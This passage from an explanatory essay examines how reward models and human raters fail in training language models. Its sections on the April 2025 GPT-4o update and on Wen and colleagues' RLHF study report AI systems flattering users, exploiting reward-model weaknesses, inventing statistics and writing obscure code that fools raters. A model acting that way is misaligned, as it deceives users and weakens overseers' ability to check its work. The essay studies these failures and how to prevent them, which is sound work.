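| Ordinal reward model with quality labels | RewardBench | 5.18% | The same |

Peng and colleagues used half of the RM-Bench questions to fit the conversion from score gaps to confidence and the other half to measure the error, so their 2.76% error is for questions much like those used in the fitting. Accuracy rose with the size of the gap, reaching 87% for the roughly half of choices with the largest gaps. A developer could use the gap to decide which verdicts to double-check.

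The ordinal reward model comes from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). For each answer, it assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 9 instead of giving a single score. Its confidence that answer A is better than answer B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. It can therefore represent an answer that some people love and others hate, which a single score cannot.

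The version with the lowest error had an advantage in the calibration test. It also trained on labels that sorted answers into good, normal and bad, the same three levels the test used to group ratings. Some material from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, has also leaked into training data, so the paper reports one set of averages that excludes RewardBench.

So most of these figures measure how well a model's confidence matches labels people chose. The label for a maths problem may be as reliable as an observed outcome, but a label for tone or safety is closer to the considered opinion of the people who built the benchmark.

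### Unfamiliar questions

Good calibration on a benchmark may not carry over to different kinds of prompts. The closest direct evidence comes from process reward models, which score partial solutions to maths problems by estimating the chance that the finished solution will be right. Researchers can check these estimates against how often attempts succeed.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models consistently overestimated the chance of success. They overestimated most when a weak model was doing the maths, because they don't account for which model has to finish the problem. Several standard corrections did poorly on competition problems outside the data used to fit them. The paper's own method, which retrains the process reward model, largely removed the bias on those problems too.

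*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) tested a different correction on held-out competition problems. The correction generally reduced calibration error, most of all for the weakest models, but not where the original scores were already well calibrated. So calibration can hold on a new problem set, but developers have to work to achieve it and then check that it holds.

Developers can check a reward model's confidence on maths problems because every problem has an answer. They have no such answers to check against when a chatbot starts getting questions about grief, or in a new language, so it seems safest to treat the reward model's confidence on those prompts as untested.

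### What happens when training searches for high scores

Training selects answers that the reward model scores highly, but none of the answers in these tests were selected that way. The effect of this selection is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

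The top-scoring answer has an average score of about 3.5 but an average quality of only about 1.8. Quality and error vary equally, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. Selecting on quality directly would have found an answer with a quality of about 2.5. The top-scoring answer is still far better than a random one, which has an average quality of 0, and searching more answers would improve it further.

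Rare but very large errors are much more harmful. Suppose one answer in 1,000 also contains a trick that adds 10 points to its score without improving its quality.

| Answers searched | Score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Score, with the trick | Quality, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.1 | 1.1 |

A search of 100 answers usually misses the trick, but a search of 10,000 almost always finds it, and the winner is then the best of only the ten or so answers that contain it. The larger search chooses a worse answer with nearly three times the score. The result is even worse when errors have truly heavy tails, meaning there is always some chance of a still larger overrating. As the search grows, the winner's average quality then falls back towards that of a random answer.

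KataGo's failure with rings of stones was an error of this kind, since it almost never came up until an opponent searched for it. A reward model could have a similar flaw and still pass a benchmark of several thousand ordinary answers if none of them exposed it.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, selected or trained answers to please the smaller ones, and then checked what the large one made of the results. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they simply kept the best of n answers, the large model's score followed this curve:

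gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here, d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual behaviour (it is the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and then shrinks. Keeping the best of 100 answers gives a d of about 1.9, and the best of 10,000 about 2.9. Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, gave a similar curve, with the logarithm of d replacing d inside the brackets. With larger reward models and more comparisons, the gain grew larger before it declined. These experiments are now old and used another model's scores as the "truth", but they provided a way to measure the problem.

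The standard precaution is to subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from its earlier behaviour. As Liu and colleagues explain, this discourages the language model from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty doesn't correct those weaknesses, though. If it is too weak, the language model will eventually find them during training, and if it is too strong, the language model will learn little.

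### Benchmark accuracy and results after training

To predict which reward model will train the best chatbot, developers usually check how often each one picks the right answer on a benchmark. Lambert calls this figure "a proxy for a proxy", because it stands in for the trained model's quality, which stands in for what people want.

*R-Align* (2026) shows that a judge's benchmark scores and a rising reward can both mislead. Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar scores on three benchmarks. Each then supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter language model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the average score of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Both judges write out their reasoning before deciding, so slower judgment did not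 prevent the problem.

*WildReward* also reports a case where the reward model with the lower benchmark score gave better training results. ArmoRM scored 90.4% on RewardBench, and the larger WildReward model scored 86.0%. Training with the WildReward model raised a Llama model's average across six tests from 58.1 to 62.6, while training with ArmoRM raised it to 60.4.

A result from one pair of models could be a fluke. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained 17 copies of a language model, each with a different reward model. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in how well the trained models did, while their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its benchmark predicts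 the quality of trained models much better than other benchmarks do.

Both papers recommend their own benchmarks, so their results should be read with some caution. A likely reason for the good results is that each benchmark resembles the job the trained models then had to do. If so, a developer should build a test that resembles the chatbot's actual use rather than expect one leaderboard to serve every purpose.

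Ordinary accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Misranking two answers the language model would hardly ever write may do no harm, whereas overrating one it could easily learn to write during training may ruin the run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) therefore weights mistakes by how much they would harm training. Its measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. For now, the most reliable way to test a reward model seems to be to train a language model with it and evaluate that model by other means.

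### Length and style

Of the cues that reward models overrate, length and formatting are the easiest to measure. RM-Bench does so by presenting right and wrong answers in different styles. In its easy version, the right answer is also the more elaborate one. In the hard version, the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting. Guessing would score 50%. Peng and colleagues report these accuracies:

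| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.3% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9% | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| WildReward-8B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |

The first three models do very well on RewardBench, but two of them do worse than guessing when style favours the wrong answer. Peng and colleagues think WildReward resists style better because real users complain about answers that are long and wrong. That may be part of the reason, but WildReward was also built on a newer language model than the others, so the difference can't all be credited to the source of the feedback.

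The size of the reward model matters too. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained one language model with reward models of different sizes. The language model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model also led to better results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat, even after a statistical adjustment for style, and to about 3% higher accuracy on a maths competition. The choice of reward model made almost no difference on code.

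Another remedy is to use labels that style cannot influence. Lambert gives the example of asking a model twice to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without. A simple program can check which answer obeys the instruction, and that answer is labeled as preferred. In narrow areas like this, such pairs can work better than pairs that someone has judged for overall quality.

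Developers could also subtract points for length, but a longer answer sometimes covers something the shorter one left out, such as a necessary warning. A fixed deduction would then favour the shorter answer. Training also makes length a less reliable cue, so the right deduction would keep changing as the language model changed.

Developers can easily monitor length by plotting the average word count during training and stopping if it climbs. Flattery can't be counted so simply, and OpenAI noticed it in GPT-4o only after releasing an update to the public.

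## GPT-4o and the approval of its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them without good reason. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

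### How the thumbs entered the reward

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data, among other changes.

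Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose a frank answer gets 8 from the primary signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6.5, even though each signal's scores are the same as before.

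OpenAI thought that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified GPT-4o's sycophancy, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It did not claim that the ratings alone caused the problem. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said more simply that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback.

### The decision to release

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

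OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. But this kind of test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that get a thumbs-up, so good ratings were almost guaranteed and were weak evidence that its advice was good.

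Experienced staff did the last check informally by spending time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions when every number was favourable. It released the update because users had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

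The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Were the testers skilled or lucky?

One correct warning is weak evidence that OpenAI should trust its testers over its metrics. Suppose skilled testers would object to 80% of bad updates, while testers with no skill would object to 30% of all updates, good or bad. Skilled testers would then be only about 2.7 times as likely as unskilled ones to object to a bad update. There is also a selection effect, since the public heard about these doubts only because the update failed. If some testers had felt uneasy about an earlier update that turned out fine, OpenAI would have had little reason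 to publish that.

The testers had also had little chance to learn from results. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, far fewer cases than a nurse sees in years on a ward.

Still, people may need no special training to recognise flattery intuitively, because they meet it all their lives. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people asked directly about sycophancy rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. So the testers may well have recognised something real. Predicting its effect on users is a separate skill, which nobody has tested.

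OpenAI could find out fairly cheaply by having testers record, before each release, the probability that the company will have to withdraw or repair the update, and then scoring those forecasts. It could also interview uneasy testers about particular replies, as researchers did with the neonatal nurses, to turn their vague impressions into a list of testable cues.

### Fast feedback on the wrong thing

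Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings record whether the user was pleased. They arrive within seconds and in enormous quantities, so at first they seem to meet the psychological standards for good feedback very well. But someone who asks whether to quit their job may give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up straight away and discover six months later that it was terrible advice. By then, hardly anyone will go back and change the rating.

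This is a wicked environment in Hogarth and colleagues' sense, and more ratings won't correct users' general tendency to overrate replies that take their side. The ratings still have some value because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users can catch a broken recipe or an answer to the wrong question, but they are much less likely to catch a mistake they already believe.

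### How people rate flattering answers

Controlled experiments mostly confirm that people like being agreed with. The best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

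Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they were also 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again, about one point more certain on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Many called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", so they evidently did not see its replies as flattery.

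The comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the researchers told the other chatbot in the live study to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared approval with condemnation, and some of the gap may come from people disliking or heeding the condemnation. The forum's verdict is also only a widely shared opinion.

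Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed the first problem by including a neutral chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed. They followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, and they rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people mostly said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

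Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also measured accuracy, but on different tasks from the ones people rated. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the "objective" version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet the 200 people who discussed policy questions with these chatbots were less satisfied with the objective version, rating it 3.76 out of 5 on average against 4.41 for the ordinary one, and found it less respectful. Its tone may explain the lower ratings, because the instructions changed both the chatbot's tone and how much it agreed with users.

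The two most sycophantic versions did not get better ratings than the ordinary one. This suggests that approval rises with agreeableness up to roughly the level of today's chatbots and then levels off. If so, user ratings would give developers a reason not to make chatbots franker, but no reason to keep making them more flattering. The April update seems to conflict with this idea, since its test users liked a model that was more sycophantic than usual, but they may have liked its other changes.

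### What the flattery does to judgment

The evidence of harm is more mixed. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) used a quiz with known answers, so its results did not depend on anyone's opinion of who was right. People corrected or abandoned more of their wrong beliefs after using a less sycophantic chatbot than after using a more sycophantic one.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result. They had 1,510 people make decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision. The chatbot was sycophantic: 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. People who leaned in opposite directions still moved closer together after talking to it, by 0.22 standard deviations. They would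 have moved further apart if they had taken what it said at face value, which is what 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the result had expected them to do.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect the advice to be slanted and allow for that, so they can still learn from it. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the supporting share rose to 77% and the benefit almost disappeared. People also rated this version slightly less useful, by 0.07 points, which fits the idea that approval levels off.

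I don't think this shows that flattery is harmless. The chatbot helped despite its sycophancy, and a franker one might have helped more. Participants also had little pride at stake in most of the decisions, unlike in a quarrel with a sister.

Training a model to agree with people might also make its confidence less accurate. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Its calibration error was 10.3%, compared with 9.7% before the training. Despite the title, a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect, because the training was short and the model had tended to resist the planted answers beforehand.

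### Wentworth's argument

OpenAI's metrics looked best when the company most needed a warning. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth had argued that we should expect this from training on human approval. Engineers normally make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth illustrates how this can fail with a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop the software from reporting the rest. The dashboard shows fewer errors, while customers have at least as many problems as before.

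Wentworth thinks training on human feedback has the same structure. A person looks at what the AI did and rewards it if it looks good. This removes the faults that people notice and leaves the ones they systematically miss, so developers have fewer clues when they look for the rest. Selection alone can produce this result, even if the AI is not clever and does not intend to deceive anyone. Wentworth fears that a catastrophic fault could eventually arrive with no warning signs.

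GPT-4o supports the first half of this claim better than the second. Training for approval produced a fault that OpenAI could not detect from the approval data. But the fault was obvious once the model was in wide use, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Trial and error worked, but only after the fault had affected users. A milder fault might have lasted much longer, since the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study mistook flattery for objectivity.

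Wentworth also calls human feedback the only alignment strategy he knows of that actively breaks this loop. That seems too strong, because developers can keep other measurements out of the training.

### Getting the missing signal

The most direct remedy is to ask people for ratings after they know the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on ratings from a language model playing the customer. The simulated customer rated one version immediately after the chat and the other only after learning whether the product it had bought met its needs. Then 200 real people tried the chatbots and rated them before and after learning the outcome.

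| Trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome | Benefit to the shopper | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for a product that lacks what the shopper needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the best price. The two chatbots receive nearly the same immediate ratings. The first had learned to falsely claim, for instance, that televisions had 8K resolution.

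This works well when somebody knows which outcome to check and can simulate it or wait for it. Wentworth's example of leaded petrol is harder because engines ran better at once, but the damage to people took decades to show. Personal advice is probably somewhere in between.

Follow-up surveys can detect some slower effects. In Ibrahim and colleagues' weekly surveys, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their conversations more highly than people who used the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations but did not improve their psychosocial health over a month.

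The wording of such a survey matters a lot. After the incident, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. But participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed, so a survey with questions only about the chatbot might still have rewarded flattery.

Targeted tests for sycophancy don't require asking users, and OpenAI promised to add them to its release process. One test won't be enough, because models that score the same on one measure can differ widely on another. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions both validated users 94% of the time, but one kept the right answer under pressure 44.7% of the time and the other 8.7%.

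OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These changes would probably prevent another sudden increase in sycophancy like the one in April 2025. They seem less likely to reduce the ordinary level of sycophancy, which users are used to and appear to like. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026, and every one raised more arguments for the view the user leaned toward than against it. They found no significant trend in this imbalance since 2024.

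## Raters with a few minutes per answer

ChatGPT's users gave a thumbs-up to answers they liked, but nobody had asked them to check whether the answers were true. Paid raters are often told to judge correctness, but they usually have only a few minutes per answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to such raters when training favours answers that win approval, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does. They reported that approval rose while correctness barely changed. A later re-examination found serious faults in how they had trained the models, which undermine some but not all of their conclusions.

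### Long stories and short programs

The first task used questions about stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. A language model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct if it passed all the puzzle's tests (34 on average).

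Wen and colleagues trained models in three ways:

- On the stories, one reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions.
- Also on the stories, a general reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers.
- On the programs, the model earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

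For the stories, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could see the whole text. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups saw answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and were paid more for correct verdicts. In a trial round, the researchers had dropped people who were very inaccurate or who just agreed with the model, so the remaining raters should have been harder to fool than average.

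| What the training rewarded | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories: general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs: the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The 58.5% in the first row is worse than chance, because someone who approved answers by tossing a coin would be wrong half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

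These figures make approval much less informative. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and raters approve 80% of the right ones. If they also approve 46.7% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 63% chance of being right. If they approve 70.2% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% chance for an answer nobody has rated.

The raters made more errors after the training even though they worked at least as hard. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors, depending on the setting, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people.

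### What fooled them

Raters explained their verdicts in writing, so Wen and colleagues could see what had persuaded them. Before training, the model's arguments for its wrong answers were often poor. They might start by supporting answer A and end by supporting B, or include an irrelevant quotation. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." It also picked out real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, so even a rater who looked them up might accept it.

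When checking programs, raters tended to look first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less such code. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of those tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the puzzle's official tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same puzzle passed 58.3%, but it failed the first test the rater wrote.

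Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased far less than under the other rewards. The story model's explanations were mostly unconvincing, and raters often chose "not sure." So the choice of reward, rather than training itself, made the wrong answers persuasive.

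### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026) originally wanted to build on this work. When they reran the training on the stories with the general reward model, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then went through the code and found two faults.

The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The language model received only the first 482 tokens of the story, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these shortened stories were enough to settle the questions, and it answered no for about 86–88% of them. That is one model's estimate, but GPT-4o chose the right answer from the full text at least 92% of the time, so it could probably interpret the stories competently.

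When a language model is asked how a story ends but has seen only the opening, it has to guess and then argue for its guess. The reward model can't check whether the guess is right or whether a quotation is real, so it can only score how the argument sounds. Training under those conditions could hardly have produced anything except more persuasive guesses.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also had the language model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

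To find out how much of this was due to the story, they removed it again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on access to the story. But the original symptom, correctness falling while the reward rose, did not come back. This counts against their claim that the symptom came entirely from the missing text. The newer model or the new instructions must have played some part, and nobody has tested those two separately. Looking for this symptom would also miss a model that stayed at chance while its arguments became more convincing, though that model would mislead raters just the same.

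### What each side gets right

In their reply, Wen and colleagues defended the flawed reward models as a deliberate part of the design. Real raters in a hurry can't check a long article for every answer, they argued, and they had never instructed the models to deceive anyone. They added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper presents its setup as standard practice and doesn't mention these choices. (An appendix table does list what one of the reward models received, and the story isn't on the list.)

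The reply is reasonable about raters but doesn't really cover what happened here. A hurried rater can still look up one suspicious quotation, but the reward model could not. The judges in the earlier study that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent didn't have the story either, but they had a tool that marked whether each quotation appeared in it. Cutting off the text that the *language model* reads also doesn't imitate a hurried rater.

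But the critique reran only one of the three training setups and recruited no new raters, so nobody knows how people would judge the repaired model's answers. A model that is right 72% of the time might still argue very convincingly when it is wrong. The programming experiment also had less severe faults. The software cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. These faults could explain some of the effect, but the models could still read most of the puzzles in full.

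Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they mention that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They question how much it happens when developers train on paid raters' judgments in the ordinary way. The story experiment now provides very little evidence on that question. It is still good evidence about the raters, who did have the whole story in front of them yet approved 65–70% of the wrong answers after training.

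### No cue, no time, no feedback

The reward model and the raters both accepted bad arguments, but for different reasons. Nothing the reward model received depended on what the story said, so it could reward only plausibility, and even unlimited computing time wouldn't have helped. Plausibility was a poor guide because the researchers had paired each right answer with the wrong answer that had attracted the most votes. In the terms of the lens model, the available cues barely predicted the outcome.

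The story contained the cues the raters needed, but they didn't have time to find them. At a typical reading speed of around 240 words a minute, a story of nearly 4,000 words takes about 16 minutes to read, and a rater with three minutes can read roughly 700 words. A sensible rater would probably go straight to the passages that the argument mentions. But the model chose those passages, so the rater would end up reading the evidence for one side.

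More time would help raters judge the stories, as the untimed readers show, but it is less clear that it would help with the programs. The training had rewarded passing simple tests, so a rater who spent ten extra minutes writing more simple tests would learn little. They would need to try large or unusual inputs, and to have some reason to suspect that their usual tests were no longer enough.

Wen and colleagues describe warm-up examples and screening, but they don't mention telling raters after each verdict whether it was right. Without that feedback, a rater fooled by one set of invented statistics would have had no reason to distrust the next.

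Developers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If raters are still wrong when they have plenty of time, they probably lack a cue or the knowledge to use it. If they do well with plenty of time but badly with three minutes, the limit is too short. If they make the same mistake in their hundredth verdict as in their first, nobody is telling them about it.

### How much time raters get, and whether more helps

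Raters often spend less than three minutes on a judgment. Wen and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers producing preference data often spend about a minute on each comparison. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 annotators judged feedback on stories, spending a median of 82 seconds on each piece of feedback. The rating instructions in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) allow more time, 2 to 5 minutes per item, and remind raters that quality matters more than speed.

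A time limit can also bias the verdicts recorded for raters. In *HoT* (2025), participants had two minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, using only the reasoning it gave. If they ran out of time, *HoT* recorded the verdict as "incorrect," on the grounds that failing to verify an answer suggests low confidence in it. It also discarded responses given in under five seconds, because some people had clicked at random to finish sooner. Both choices are defensible, but the first would give a long, sound argument more "incorrect" verdicts than a short one just because it takes longer to read.

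The best recent experiment on extra time used a related task. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision. Some had a chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all.

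With the longer time limit, people who began without the chatbot wrote much better essays and remembered the documents better. The extra time did little for people who had the chatbot from the start. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they seem not to have noticed the difference. Zhi and colleagues didn't study raters, who don't write essays. But raters normally start by reading the AI's answer, so a longer limit alone probably wouldn't help them much. It might work better to have raters look at the source and form a view before they see the model's argument.

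### When expertise can replace time

An experienced programmer may recognise a common bug at a glance, and so can check more in ten minutes than a student can. Expertise helps much less when the answer depends on one particular document. A professor of literature who hasn't read a story still has to read it to judge an answer about it. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability, so their results can't show how much better experts would have done.

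Companies haven't always matched raters' expertise to the questions. In 2023 Bloomberg reported, in a passage quoted by OSNews, that Google's contract workers assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, sometimes with a three-minute deadline. According to Android Authority, Google did at one time tell Gemini raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths.

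Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that, from late 2024, contractors could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. Under new guidance, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they lacked the knowledge. One contractor objected that this would reduce accuracy. Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

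The note is a good idea if somebody uses it to discount the rating. Otherwise the new rule seems clearly worse than the old one. Someone who can't follow the chemistry in an answer can still rate it on layout and tone, and that rating looks the same as a chemist's.

### What raters hear about their mistakes

Accounts of rating work cover instructions, pay and screening in much more detail than the correction of raters' errors. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, says that workers on such platforms mostly train themselves, in their own time and at their own expense. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* includes instructions for annotators to be consistent, double-check their ratings and use their best judgment when unsure. Without correction, careful annotators can follow these instructions and still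 repeat the same error in every item.

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes two arrangements at IBM for giving feedback to workers who wrote test conversations in which a chatbot had to answer from documents. Seven people inside the company could message the researchers and get personal replies. Forty people at an outside firm got feedback through an intermediary, who received it in batches and decided how to pass it on.

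Reviewers accepted 87% of the insiders' conversations and 69% of the outsiders'. The insiders also spent longer on each conversation (60 to 75 minutes, compared with 30 to 45) and tended to read more of the documents. Practice didn't reliably make up for being an outsider. Of ten outsiders who had each written more than 100 conversations, three still described the steps of the task in the wrong order, while all seven insiders gave the correct order.

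Feedback may not account for the whole gap, because the groups differed in other ways. The insiders were mostly more experienced, and IBM paid them by the hour, while the outsiders were paid only for accepted conversations and so had a reason to hurry. The insiders also reviewed the conversations, including their own group's. Everyone in the study was writing conversations, not rating answers.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) isolates the effect of feedback much better. The researchers showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a person had written. They randomly assigned people to learn the right answers either after each pair or only at the end. Immediate feedback significantly improved accuracy and brought people's confidence closer to their actual performance. Many had started with false beliefs, for example about how stiff or readable AI writing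 is, and the feedback helped correct them.

Karelaia and Hogarth found no such benefit from outcomes alone, but the Czech participants may have had something easier to learn, since a few wrong ideas about style accounted for some of their errors. Raters of long arguments or programs might need an explanation as well as the outcome, such as that a statistic appears nowhere in the text or that a program fails when the list is empty.

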